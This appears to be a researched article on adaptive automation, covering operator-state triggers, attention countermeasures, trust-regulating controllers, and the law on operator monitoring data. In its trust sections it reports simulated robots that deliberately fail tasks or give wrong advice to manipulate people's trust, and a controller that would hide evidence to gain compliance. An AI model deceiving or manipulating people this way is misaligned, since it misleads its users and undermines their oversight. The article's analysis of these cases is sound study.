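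Adaptive automation can also help by giving people more to do. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers on a simulation of the highly automated systems expected in future decades. The controllers watched traffic around Munich airport for 45 minutes and intervened only if aircraft were at risk of coming too close. In one scenario the automation stayed at its highest level, while in the other the system checked their EEG every five minutes and gave them more manual work if their vigilance had been mostly low.

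Vigilance measured by EEG fell by about 50 percent between the first and last five minutes under constant automation, and by 21 percent with the adaptive system. The share of time the software classified as low vigilance fell from 60 to 39 percent (p = 0.002). Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner (p = 0.045).

These results do not establish that the EEG triggered changes at good moments. Any schedule that gave bored controllers something to do might have worked, and Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a comparison with randomly timed changes. As in the Toulouse experiment with student controllers, the researchers also used the same EEG score to trigger the changes and to evaluate them. The eye-tracking result isn't fully independent evidence either, because the display in manual mode highlighted aircraft that a controller had not looked at for some time,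 which could itself have shortened the longest delays.

The experiment also did not measure how well the controllers did their job, because under full automation they had almost nothing to do. Higher vigilance might have helped them catch a rare failure, but the experiment did not test this.

### When adaptation makes things worse

Adaptive help can backfire if it supports the wrong part of the job. Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, had people operate a simulated ground robot while looking for threats in its video and for changes on a map. The work was visually demanding. Some participants had an aid that beeped to support their visual search, and others had one that drove the robot. The level of automation stayed the same in some scenarios and changed with the difficulty of the task in others.

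Adaptive driving automation raised workload and lowered performance, while making the beeps adaptive lowered both. *What to Automate*, an article on the same kind of experiment, argues that automation must relieve the mental resource that is in short supply. Freeing an operator's hands helps little if their eyes are overloaded. Taylor also found signs that driving automation of either kind disengaged people from the task. The participants were steering a robot remotely, so the results may not carry over to people in a moving car, who feel its motion and are at risk themselves.

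How well a trigger works can also depend on how much of a function is handed over. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared a heart-rate trigger with a performance trigger, and complete handovers with partial ones. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but when heart rate triggered a partial handover, people made nearly 114 percent more errors than with the other combinations. Heart rate worked acceptably with complete handovers, so the sensor alone can't explain the result. A second experiment found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled down within half an hour.

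Operators may not need help all the time, even with a well-chosen task. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) cite an earlier experiment by the same group in which adaptive allocation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and made it worse in between. This supports wide thresholds that leave the operator alone most of the time. It also means that false triggers can worsen performance even when the automation works perfectly.

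### The pooled results

Johnson combined 35 experiments published between 2000 and August 2025, each comparing a group using adaptive automation with one using fixed automation or working manually. Johnson expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The pooled estimates were about 0.35 for task performance (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), 0.30 for safety measures such as situation awareness and recovery from failures (0.05 to 0.55), and 0.50 for reduced workload (0.25 to 0.75).

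A g of 0.35 is a moderate improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, the average user of adaptive automation would score higher than about 64 percent of the comparison group. The decimals deserve little weight, because Johnson gives all the figures as approximate and the three intervals have identical widths, which is unusual for different outcomes.

The larger problem is that an adaptive group has more help than a group working manually, and may have more or less than a group with fixed automation. The pooled gains therefore combine the effects of the timing and the amount of automation. Johnson cites experiments by Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman in which people working with robots reported less workload with adaptive help than with either fixed help or none. Including fixed help makes the comparison more informative than one with manual work alone, but fixed and adaptive help can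 still differ in amount.

Johnson found the largest gains when the operator's state triggered changes in the automation, and the smallest and least consistent gains when the operator's performance did. The experiments also differed in their tasks and designs, so the trigger may not explain the difference. There is little evidence that adaptive systems preserve skill. Only two experiments tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

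### Should operators make the changes themselves?

Some researchers agree that the level of automation should vary during the work but want the operator to control the changes. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators delegate tasks to machines as a supervisor delegates to staff, giving more or less detailed instructions as the situation requires. Gloria Calhoun made a similar case in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022). Operators know what the machine is doing because they assigned the work, and they may also know things no sensor can detect, such as that a busy period is about to end.

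Experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues partly support this view. In a simulated process plant, they compared adaptable automation, which the operator controls, with two adaptive systems, one triggered by events and the other by falling performance. According to Johnson's summary, no mode had a clear advantage in performance. Under stress, however, people using adaptable automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident. The performance trigger sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with the other two modes. Unlike an event trigger, it implies that the operator is doing badly. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about "being taken over" when they falter, or resent losing control after a small error they could have corrected.

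Rouse gave the usual reply, that an overloaded operator has little attention to spare for requesting help. Vogl and colleagues likewise note that the extra task can intrude on pilots who already have too much to do. The spacebar experiment supports this. Participants who chose when to automate managed the fuel worse and reported a higher workload than partners who received identical help without choosing. On average, they used the automation only about 7 percent of the time, although some used it for up to 40 percent.

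Bailey and colleagues also found that people who pressed the spacebar more often were worse at tracking. They attribute this to the effort of deciding, but people who were already struggling may have asked for more help.

The spacebar was a poor version of what Miller and Parasuraman proposed, because each press gave participants only 10 seconds of relief before they had to decide again. A pilot who hands over navigation before a difficult approach decides once, while they have attention to spare. Bailey's results are a good argument against making operators ask for help repeatedly in the middle of a task, but they provide little evidence about delegation planned in advance.

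The adaptive system did not significantly improve performance when Bailey and colleagues compared the EEG group from the first experiment with the spacebar group from the second, although workload was about 20 percent lower with the EEG trigger. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

Adaptable automation relies on the operator to change it, so it cannot help one who is unconscious or has not noticed the danger. If the sensor misreads the operator, adaptive automation does not help either, and it can surprise the operator at an already difficult moment. A designer can combine the two by letting the operator delegate routine work in advance and reserving automatic changes for a few emergencies.

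### From students to emergencies

Most participants in the NASA and Old Dominion experiments were students who practised briefly and then did simplified tasks for less than an hour. Professionals have established routines, so they have less room to improve, and an unexpected change could disrupt their work. Di Flumeri's team did test professionals, but that solves only part of the problem, because emergencies are rare as well as difficult.

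Researchers make failures common in these experiments so that they can measure how people respond. In Bailey's second experiment, participants caught 91 percent of the monitored system's failures when it failed to correct 35 percent of faults, but 80 percent when it failed to correct 10 percent. Serious failures in an aircraft or a control centre are far rarer than this, and operators may be even less prepared for them. An adaptive system that keeps people alert could therefore be more valuable there than in the experiments. But its false triggers would also outnumber real emergencies by a much wider margin, and operators might learn to ignore or disable it.

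Testing this directly would take far larger trials. Suppose operators miss 10 percent of emergencies with fixed automation and 5 percent with adaptive automation, and each participant faces one emergency. The standard sample-size formula gives about 430 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

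## How do these systems change what operators notice and think?

An adaptive system can also be designed to change what the operator notices and thinks, rather than how the work is divided. It may rearrange a display, interrupt someone who is staring at the wrong thing, vary how much it explains its advice, or act directly on the brain. Designers usually justify these methods as ways of restoring attention or judgement, but the methods can also steer people without their knowledge.

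### Filtering and highlighting

The mildest method is to change what the display contains, as the Toulouse system did when it removed irrelevant aircraft and minor alarms from a busy controller's screen. Removing things can work better than adding them because people with a heavy workload miss what is added. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* reports an experiment in which participants listened for alarms while guiding simulated aircraft. They missed 2 percent of the alarms when they only listened, 29 percent when they also guided a small number of aircraft and 46 percent when they guided more.

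The number of aircraft that participants only had to monitor made no significant difference. If the load comes from decisions, a filter that removes aircraft requiring no decision from the screen may do little to help an operator hear an alarm.

Highlighting, by contrast, aims to make one item hard to miss. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) reviews several designs, including yellow chevrons that pulse once a second and pop-up videos of the action the operator should take. The videos greatly shortened reaction times to alerts in complex situations.

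Filters and highlights depend on the software correctly identifying what matters. An operator can reject a bad recommendation but is unlikely to look for an aircraft that the software has wrongly removed from the display. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or its lack of warnings, makes that even less likely.

### Breaking fixation

Operators sometimes concentrate so hard on one thing that they neglect everything else, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. A louder alarm may not help because, on one theory of attention, people have to disengage from what they are looking at before they can turn to something new, and alarms don't make them disengage. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested a "cognitive countermeasure" that briefly removes what the operator is staring at.

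The 23 participants, all French defence staff, drove a real ground robot by video link and tried to read a message on each side of a target. While they were steering close to the target, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began to drive itself back to base. The battery icon turned orange, the control mode flashed and the mission label changed to "Back to base". Everyone had learned in training to let the robot return.

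Eight of the 12 people in the control group fought the robot for control and kept trying to read the target, and all eight said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. For the other 11 participants, the video vanished for one second, an explanation replaced it for three seconds, and the video returned with the explanation overlaid for three more. All 11 understood what had happened, and 10 let the robot take control. Even with groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in 100 experiments if the display made no difference.

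| After the battery failure | Control group | Countermeasure group |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot return | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Heart rate above resting level | 11.5 beats per minute | 1.6 beats per minute |

The experiment doesn't establish that the blank screen made the countermeasure effective, because the countermeasure group also got an explicit explanation in the middle of their view, and the robot stopped while they read it. A third group with the explanation but no blanking would have separated these effects. Nine of the 11 looked away from the video area within the second it was blank, which suggests that the blanking contributed.

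The countermeasure was not adaptive either. The system sent it at the moment of the failure, regardless of what the person was doing, so it also went to the roughly four in 11 people who might have noticed the failure anyway. Dehais and colleagues suggest that eye tracking could indicate when and where to remove information. They also want designers to keep the technique as a last resort for serious hazards, because hiding information even briefly can be dangerous.

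### Controlling trust

When operators' trust in a machine doesn't match how well it works, they reject useful help or repeat its mistakes. Some researchers therefore treat trust as a quantity to regulate. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) did this by varying how much a simulated robot explained.

Participants searched 15 buildings per mission, half of which contained gunmen. Before each search, the robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70 percent of the time. It could give the recommendation alone, add a bar showing the danger level, or also show seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers fitted a model to data from 196 people recruited online, then used it to control the display in a loop:

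1. Estimate the probability that the person's trust is high and that their workload is high.
2. Choose how much to explain, given these estimates, the current recommendation and whether the last one was right.
3. Observe whether the person follows the recommendation and how quickly they respond.
4. Update both estimates and repeat for the next building.

The software infers trust from compliance. It starts with an 87.1 percent probability that trust is high. In the fitted model, people with high trust reject a recommendation 2.13 percent of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7 percent of the time. If someone rejects the first one, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of high trust:

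(0.871 × 0.0213) ÷ (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

A single refusal cuts the estimate of trust from 87 to 13 percent. (The full model also allows for trust changing between buildings.) "Trust" in this model means little more than the person's latest answer. The software can't distinguish someone who distrusts robots from someone who spots a gunman in the thermal images and rightly refuses light armour.

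The system estimates workload from response time, treating answers faster than about 1.2 seconds as a sign of low workload. The designers set how much correct decisions and quick responses each counted. When both counted equally, the controller never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. When correct decisions had 91 or 95 percent of the weight, it showed the images to people who very probably trusted the robot. Those people needed the images most because they were likely to follow a bad recommendation.

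Akash and colleagues tested these policies on another 197 people. Always showing the images produced the best decisions, and the sparser displays produced faster responses. The adaptive policies fell between always explaining fully and always explaining least on both decision quality and speed. No group received randomly timed explanations, so the tests can't show that the trust estimates were useful.

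### When the objective is compliance

The same loop could serve a different objective. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, and anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. The average search times follow from the robot's accuracy:

| Robot recommends | Chance of gunmen | Person complies | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 30% | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
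| Heavy armour | 70% | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

Someone who sees only the recommendation should therefore refuse light armour every time. A controller rewarded for compliance would instead try to get people to accept light armour. In the fitted model, the thermal images were usually the display most likely to turn high trust into low trust, because they exposed the robot's errors. The barest display was best at preserving high trust when the robot recommended light armour after a correct recommendation. Such a controller would therefore tend to hide the images when they could prevent an injury.

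Trust is a poor objective for similar reasons. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot arm that cleared a table while a person watched and could step in. In a simulation where the robot had a 90 percent chance of dropping the wine glass, the policy that maximised trust reached for the glass first, when the person was most likely to intervene and so would not see it fail. The policy that maximised the team's score tested the person's trust with a fish can. If the person did not intervene, the robot deliberately failed to pick up plastic bottles, so that the person would lose confidence and rescue the glass. This policy scored better on average, at −1.36 against −1.65.

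The deliberate failures helped the team but gave the person false evidence about how well the robot could handle bottles. The arm could not speak. A robot that could display a warning about the glass would have an honest alternative.

A robot can learn to deceive people even when its objective is correct. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that advised a person on whether to wear protective gear. They assumed that people with little trust in the robot would do the opposite of what it recommended. A robot rewarded only for the mission's success learned to give these people the wrong advice, and when a person's trust was near the middle, the robot acted to lower it. Adding a reward for gaining trust reduced this behaviour. In one set of simulations, it also made the mission score about 8 percent worse for people who started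 with low trust. When trust started high, the loss was negligible.

This result depends on the assumption that people do the opposite of advice they distrust. When the simulated person ignored such advice instead, the robot had nothing to gain from lying. *ToP-ToM* (2023) found the same reverse psychology in a simulated bluffing game, again with modelled people. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, later derived a kind of trust reward for which the maximum loss in performance can be calculated.

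A machine can also get people to agree with it by recommending what they already want. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), participants trusted a robot most, and accepted more of its recommendations, when it adopted their priorities. This agreement is welcome when the priorities are reasonable, but it would be dangerous with a pilot determined to land in a storm.

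Trained operators may not respond to explanations as these models assume. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on simplified cockpit tasks. Software calculated workload from the tasks in progress and offered or imposed automation accordingly. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002) but did not significantly increase their trust (p = 0.098). Aviators also understood and anticipated events better with the plainer display. Their trust depended mainly on whether they could accept or decline the automation (p = 0.002). A controller that adjusted explanations to regulate trust might therefore have little effect on such crews' trust and mostly change how much they have to read.

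### Training and stimulating the brain

Neurofeedback shows people a measure of their own brain activity so they can learn to regulate it. Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, describe a 2002 experiment by Prinzel, Pope and Freeman that used an EEG engagement index divided into six ranges. Participants estimated which range they were in and then learned whether they were right. They reached 70 percent accuracy, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing. They then worked with an adaptive system driven by the index. They kept their engagement steadier than untrained participants did, so the system switched tasks less often. They also performed better and reported less workload, although fewer interruptions may explain some of this.

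Electrical stimulation doesn't require the operator to learn anything. In transcranial direct current stimulation, a weak current passes between electrodes on the scalp and makes the brain cells beneath them slightly more or less ready to fire. In a 2020 review, Dehais and colleagues cite studies in which stimulation increased alertness, improved visual attention and helped people with several tasks at once. They give no effect sizes, and they recommend caution because long-term effectiveness and side effects still need investigation.

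Operators don't always need more alertness. A drowsy person watching an empty radar screen may benefit, but the people who fought the robot for control were already highly engaged, with raised heart rates. Stimulating someone in that state might strengthen the fixation. A current also carries no information, so the operator can't check it against the instruments as they could a warning.

The review proposes a sequence of methods. The system would continuously show operators their own mental state (neurofeedback), then suggest that they delegate tasks, then alter the display, and take over only if all of these failed. Neurofeedback comes first because it lets operators decide how to respond, even though it concerns the brain directly.

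### When operator and machine learn from each other

In co-adaptation, the software adjusts to the operator while the operator learns how the software reacts. Short experiments may miss the benefits. In *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, people controlled several simulated remotely piloted aircraft on three days in one week. They either had help that their physiological signals activated, had help that they activated themselves, or had no help. Performance did not differ significantly on the first two days, but on the third it was best with physiological activation. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the people learning and how much from the software learning, and the physiological system may also have provided a different amount of help.

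People may also learn to produce whatever signal the system rewards. Stephens and colleagues warn that an adaptive system may inadvertently train its operators' physiological responses. Suppose a system automates a tiring task whenever the NASA engagement index rises. Clenching the jaw would raise the index because it adds muscle activity to the EEG, much of it in the beta band, and the system would treat this jaw tension as engagement. An operator who happened to clench would get a rest, and might come to clench more often without noticing the connection.

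The proposed remedy is a second, slower loop that tracks long-term trends and adjusts the system's strategy. But if an operator becomes a little more exhausted each week, software that keeps recalibrating their normal level may come to treat exhaustion as normal. Comparing the signal with independent evidence, such as the operator's response to occasional test events, would help distinguish real changes from learned ones.

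### Support or manipulation?

Suppose an airliner is descending towards high ground while the pilot reprogrammes the flight computer and misses two alarms. An eye tracker detects that the pilot is staring at the computer. The system blanks that screen for a second and then shows a terrain warning there, which the pilot has not been told it can do.

Blanking a pilot's screen is manipulation if manipulation means influencing people without their knowledge. Announcing the change as it happens would be useless, because the pilot could miss the announcement like any other alarm. But the airline could have explained the technique in training. It also has a practical reason to do so, because a pilot who mistakes the blank screen for a fault may try to fix it.

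Training would also allow pilots to consent in advance. Their consent would be weak if refusing meant losing their jobs. It would also cover only what the airline had described, so agreeing to emergency warnings would not cover a later update that hides explanations to increase compliance.

A stricter test is whether the influence respects the person's reasoning. The blank screen does not, because it triggers a reflex, but it lasts only a second and is followed by true, relevant information that the pilot can weigh. By contrast, the robot that drops bottles on purpose relies on the person reasoning correctly from false evidence.

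The pilot can still refuse to climb. One participant in the ground-robot experiment also refused to comply, and spent the last 50 seconds trying to read the target because they believed enough power remained. In an earlier flight simulation that Dehais and colleagues cite, two of 13 pilots knowingly continued a dangerous landing despite a countermeasure. These cases show that the technique is limited as a safety device, but also that it left the decision to the operator. Freedom to refuse is not enough by itself, though, because the reverse-psychology robot depends on people refusing its advice.

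It is also not enough for the influence to serve the operator's interests. The warning protects the pilot and everyone else on board, but the robots that misled people also improved the team's results. Interests matter more when the pilot's differ from the airline's. An airline could use the same blanking to draw attention to fuel costs, and the pilot would have good grounds to object even if every figure were accurate.

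Designers can reply that every interface steers attention, so there is no neutral display for an adaptive one to distort. Someone has to decide which instrument goes in the centre and which alarm is red, and aircraft already suppress some warnings during takeoff. This is a good answer to people who object to any steering at all.

But a fixed display is the same for everyone, so pilots can learn its quirks and regulators can inspect it. A system that senses the operator's state can intervene when that person is least likely to question it. It can also show two people different evidence for the same recommendation, as the trust controller did, and neither would know what the other had seen. Sensing is not wrong in itself, since good instructors also watch a student's state before deciding when to speak. But it makes the system's objective more important and strengthens the case for letting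 operators call up whatever the software has hidden.

A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the operator fully understood it. A pilot who knew about the blanking would still look up when the screen went dark, so the airline has no good reason to keep it secret. Unannounced blanking may be excusable in a single emergency, but not as a policy. Reverse psychology fails the test, because a person who knew about it would reverse the advice again. Hiding the thermal images to preserve trust also fails, because anyone who knew why they were missing would ask to see them.

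## Who may use data about an operator's body and brain?

The body and brain data that an adaptive system uses to help an operator can also reveal the operator's health, alertness and habits. An employer could use the data to improve a roster or to dismiss someone, and a court could use it to decide who caused a crash. The operator's protection depends largely on where the data goes and how the law classifies it.

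### Four concerns about monitoring

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) sets out four ethical concerns about systems that estimate an operator's mental state. The report comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops teams of people and drone swarms for the armed forces and emergency services, and is itself exploring automation that responds to the operator's mental state. Longo reviews literature and does not measure how often these harms occur.

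One concern is that employers may present surveillance as support. They may collect data to detect fatigue, then use them in productivity rankings, promotion decisions or disciplinary cases. Using data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting them is called function creep.

Another concern is what Longo calls "asymmetric transparency", where the system monitors the operator closely but the operator cannot see how the system works. A drone operator might notice that the swarm has become more autonomous but not know which signal caused the change. Operators in this position may rely on the system too much, lose track of the situation or be unable to step in.

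Moral deskilling is the loss of practical judgement through lack of practice. Suppose a system takes over triage, the ranking of casualties for treatment, whenever a rescue coordinator's workload is high. The coordinator would miss the hard cases that build judgement but would still be responsible for them. This extends Bainbridge's argument about manual skill to moral decisions. There is little evidence for it, because moral skill is hard to measure and few experiments have tested even manual skill after people have used adaptive automation.

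Software trained on neurotypical people may also misclassify neurodivergent operators. Someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for example, might look around more than the people in the training data while following the task just as well. The system might then take work away from them, or their employer might supervise them more closely or judge them unfit.

These problems can make each other worse. An operator who can't see why the software flagged them will struggle to show that the flag was wrong, so the error may stay on their record.

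### The case for monitoring

Passengers cannot check whether a driver is fit to drive, and drivers can't always tell either. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates Britain's railways and tramways, warns in its fatigue guidance that people can be completely unaware of how much fatigue is impairing them, or even that they have briefly nodded off. It adds that fatigue has no equivalent of a blood test. Self-reporting will therefore miss some cases, even among honest drivers who would lose no pay by stopping. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25 percent of road crashes in the European Union.

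This is a strong argument for measuring alertness and warning the driver, but a weaker one for sending the driver's name to a manager. A vibrating seat can wake someone even if nobody records the event. But an alarm can't cure a sleep disorder or fix an exhausting roster. Anonymous totals could reveal a bad roster, but finding a driver with a sleep disorder requires a name, which could go to a doctor instead of a manager.

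### Where one fatigue reading can go

Guardian, a device made by the Australian company Seeing Machines, monitors truck and tram drivers for fatigue and distraction. Transport for London described the equipment as two infrared sensors on the dashboard, cameras facing the driver and the road, and a vibrating mechanism under the seat. In *Toll Transport Pty Ltd v Transport Workers' Union of Australia* (2018), the Fair Work Commission, an Australian employment tribunal, examined what happens to the device's readings. Toll, a transport company, wanted to fit Guardian to more of its trucks, and the union objected.

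If a Toll tanker driver's eyes close for too long, an alarm sounds and the seat vibrates immediately. At that point, the eye data has been used only to wake the driver.

Toll also gets a notification in near real time. Under its procedures, a third fatigue event, or a second alert that ends the driver's shift, leads to a discussion with the line manager. The manager may arrange training, leave or different hours, and may consider a medical referral. At that point, a reading about one night can cast doubt on whether the person should drive at all. The stakes are higher for an airline pilot, who cannot fly commercially without a valid medical certificate.

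Toll's policy says the system is meant to get drivers home safely, not to discipline them. But it allows discipline for behaviour "inconsistent with their fatigue obligations", which could include coming to work without enough sleep. Dean Clifford, a driver who testified for the union, objected that Toll did not have to find out why someone had three events. He accepted that there was evidence of Toll handling one such case supportively, but pointed out that it did not have to treat the next driver the same way.

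After a crash, an insurer might want the same history to decide whether to pay a claim or what to charge the company next year. Police and regulators also ask Toll for information about incidents. A prosecutor might use an alert to argue that the driver knew they were tired and kept driving, while the driver's lawyer might use earlier alerts to argue that the company also knew the driver was tired.

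People can make any of these changes of purpose in good faith, but each one requires more accurate readings. When the condition being detected is rare, most alerts may be false. That may be acceptable if an alert only makes a seat vibrate, but not if it is used as evidence in a disciplinary hearing or a trial.

The Fair Work Commission was satisfied that Toll's procedures dealt adequately with the misuse of data and allowed the company to go ahead. It considered whether Toll's plan was reasonable in light of the union's concerns, not whether it was the least intrusive way to manage fatigue. The decision also relied on safeguards that Toll had written itself. Drivers would have firmer protection if those safeguards were in a collective agreement that the company couldn't change alone.

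### Consent when a job depends on it

An operator who refuses monitoring may lose shifts or the job, and Longo argues that workplace hierarchies make truly voluntary consent difficult. In the armed forces, a superior may order monitoring. Changing employer may not help either, because some of Toll's customers required Guardian in their contracts and several competitors already used it. If a licensing authority required monitoring, a pilot who refused would have to leave the profession.

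For these reasons, European data protection authorities have advised that employees can rarely give valid consent to their employer, so the employer usually needs another legal basis for using their data. A union can bargain for employees who can't do so individually, but a collective agreement may still leave a minority exposed. For example, most members might accept a camera that works well for them but misreads a few colleagues.

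A pilot who agrees to fatigue detection today is not agreeing to software that might later search the stored recordings for early signs of neurological disease.

### The Croydon dispute

In November 2016 a tram entered a bend in Croydon, south London, at 46 miles per hour, where the limit was 13. It overturned and killed seven people. BBC News' *Croydon crash* reports that investigators found signs that the driver had "lost awareness". London Trams, part of Transport for London, fitted Guardian to its fleet in October 2017.

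Aslef, the drivers' union, balloted its members on industrial action. It complained that installation of the device had begun without discussion with staff, and said there was no evidence that it would have prevented the crash. Transport for London replied that the device would improve safety. Drivers also reported headaches, dry eyes and blurred vision. According to SHP Online, an Aslef organiser said around 20 members had raised concerns, while Transport for London said the device had passed independent tests.

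Aslef suspended a strike planned for 13 November after talks at ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Under the terms reported in British Trams Online's *Tramlink strike suspended*, a professor of ophthalmology would assess the device, and the operating company would switch it off if it was causing problems. An independent company was already reviewing the causes of fatigue, and Aslef planned to use that review to press for a 35-hour week.

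Evidence from the Toll case suggests that the infrared light is unlikely to damage eyes. Stephen Dain, an optometrist who testified for Toll, put exposure at less than one five-hundredth of one relevant safety limit and considered it safe even over a 14-hour shift. But he relied on other people's measurements, and the union pointed out that nobody had studied the device in road transport. His evidence also does not explain the Croydon drivers' headaches.

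The regulator accepted the Croydon system in 2020. In a letter to the accident investigators, Stewart (2020), of the Office of Rail and Road, reported 382 fatigue events between April 2018 and February 2019 and 167 between April 2019 and January 2020. This is a fall from about 35 a month to 17. The number of drivers with more than one event in a shift fell from 13 to 6.

Guardian's alarms may not have caused the fall, because the operator had also used the data to redesign work schedules between the two periods. Inside Croydon's *Tram union calls off strikes after breakthrough in talks* (2019) reports that in May 2019 the operator offered drivers 13 more rest days a year and promised to recruit 10 more drivers, partly because of growing evidence that fatigue had contributed to the crash. If better schedules and more rest caused the fall, that would support the union's view that management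 should treat the causes of fatigue. But Guardian helped to identify those causes, so the figures also support collecting data.

Aslef's doubt about preventing another such crash also has some merit. The regulator accepted Guardian as one of several measures, including a system that automatically brakes speeding trams at 13 high-risk places. That system measures the tram's speed, so it works whatever the cause of the driver's inattention and collects nothing about the driver's body. It cannot replace Guardian everywhere, because an inattentive driver can hit a pedestrian without speeding.

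By 2020 the operator was using the readings for more than waking drivers. It received alerts through a data centre in Arizona, counted repeat events for each driver, mapped where drivers tended to be tired or distracted, and used the maps in training. Stewart also notes that the operator managed fatigue events through its "performance procedures", but doesn't say whether anyone faced discipline. Croydon has since upgraded the device. Seeing Machines' *Croydon Tramlink Advancing Safety, Wellbeing and Operational Excellence with Guardian* (2026) promotes its use for long-term trends and scheduling. Drivers may well welcome better schedules, but managers could also use the same records to rank drivers.

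### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act's July 2026 amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not protect a fighter pilot.

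Fatigue detection falls outside the ban. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* follow the Act in treating fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. Their examples include a system that detects fatigue in professional pilots or drivers and suggests a break.

The ban covers emotions inferred from eye tracking, heartbeat or EEG, and its exceptions are narrow under the guidelines. The safety exception applies to protecting life and health, not property. The employer must show that the monitoring is necessary and consider less intrusive alternatives. General stress monitoring and software to detect burnout remain illegal. An employer may measure boredom or anxiety only where the emotion creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery, and may not use the data to assess performance.

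As a result, an employer that measures a crane operator's boredom under the safety exception may not reuse the data, but the ban doesn't limit the reuse of fatigue data because it doesn't cover them. General data protection law still restricts reuse for incompatible purposes, but leaves more room for argument about which purposes are compatible.

The boundary between physical states and emotions is also unclear. A low value on NASA's engagement index could mean that a pilot is drowsy, which is a physical state, or bored, which the guidelines treat as an emotion. Mental workload is even harder to classify. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says there is little room for debate about which workplaces and users the ban covers, but does not say the same about what counts as an emotion or about the exceptions. A vendor might therefore avoid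 the ban by relabelling a boredom detector as a fatigue detector.

Employers must also consult workers or their representatives under national procedures before introducing such systems. Emotion recognition that the Act permits counts as high-risk, which brings further duties. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### Warnings without records in EU vehicles

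The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars, vans, trucks and buses to monitor drivers and warn them when they are drowsy or distracted. The drowsiness requirement has covered all new vehicles since July 2024, and the distraction requirement since July 2026. The monitoring systems must work as a closed loop, keep only the data they need, delete them immediately after processing and never make them available to third parties.

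The drowsiness system must also work without biometric information. It typically looks for signs such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, or a car wandering in its lane. Drivers can silence the warnings until they restart the vehicle, but they cannot switch off the monitoring. Draft technical rules for distraction systems from the Council of the EU allow the use of a camera but forbid the system to identify the person.

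These rules prevent most function creep because they leave no data to reuse. However, they apply to the warning systems that the law requires, and an employer can install another system. Seeing Machines offers truck operators a service with "human intervention" that goes beyond what the EU rules require. Data protection law covers such additions, but the closed-loop rule does not appear to. The vehicle rules also do not cover trams or aircraft.

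They offer little protection against misclassification. A manufacturer may validate a drowsiness system on as few as 10 people. If one driver in 50 has a condition that causes the software to misclassify them, a random group of 10 has an 82 percent chance of including nobody with that condition.

### Laws on brain data

Some newer rules single out data from the nervous system. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It warns against using the technology at work to monitor productivity or profile employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation isn't binding, and it relies on consent, which is weakest in the workplace.

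In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado and Connecticut added neural data to consumer privacy laws that exclude people acting as employees. California's privacy law covers employees of larger businesses and gives them rights to see and delete their data and to limit some uses. But its definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so it would cover a pilot's EEG but not a drowsiness estimate from a camera filming the eyelids, even if both led to the same conclusion.

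A law would avoid this gap if it protected conclusions about an operator's state rather than data from particular kinds of sensor. It would treat the conclusion "this pilot was drowsy at 03:10" the same way whether the evidence came from electrodes, eyelid movements or steering.

### Comparing safeguards

Each safeguard meets some of Longo's concerns and leaves others.

| Safeguard | Concern it meets | What it leaves open |
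|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Surveillance, because readings don't reach the employer | The operator may still not know why the system acted |
| Immediate deletion | Function creep | The operator loses evidence that might clear them |
| Separation from discipline | Surveillance, and the incentive to hide fatigue | Police and courts may still obtain stored data |
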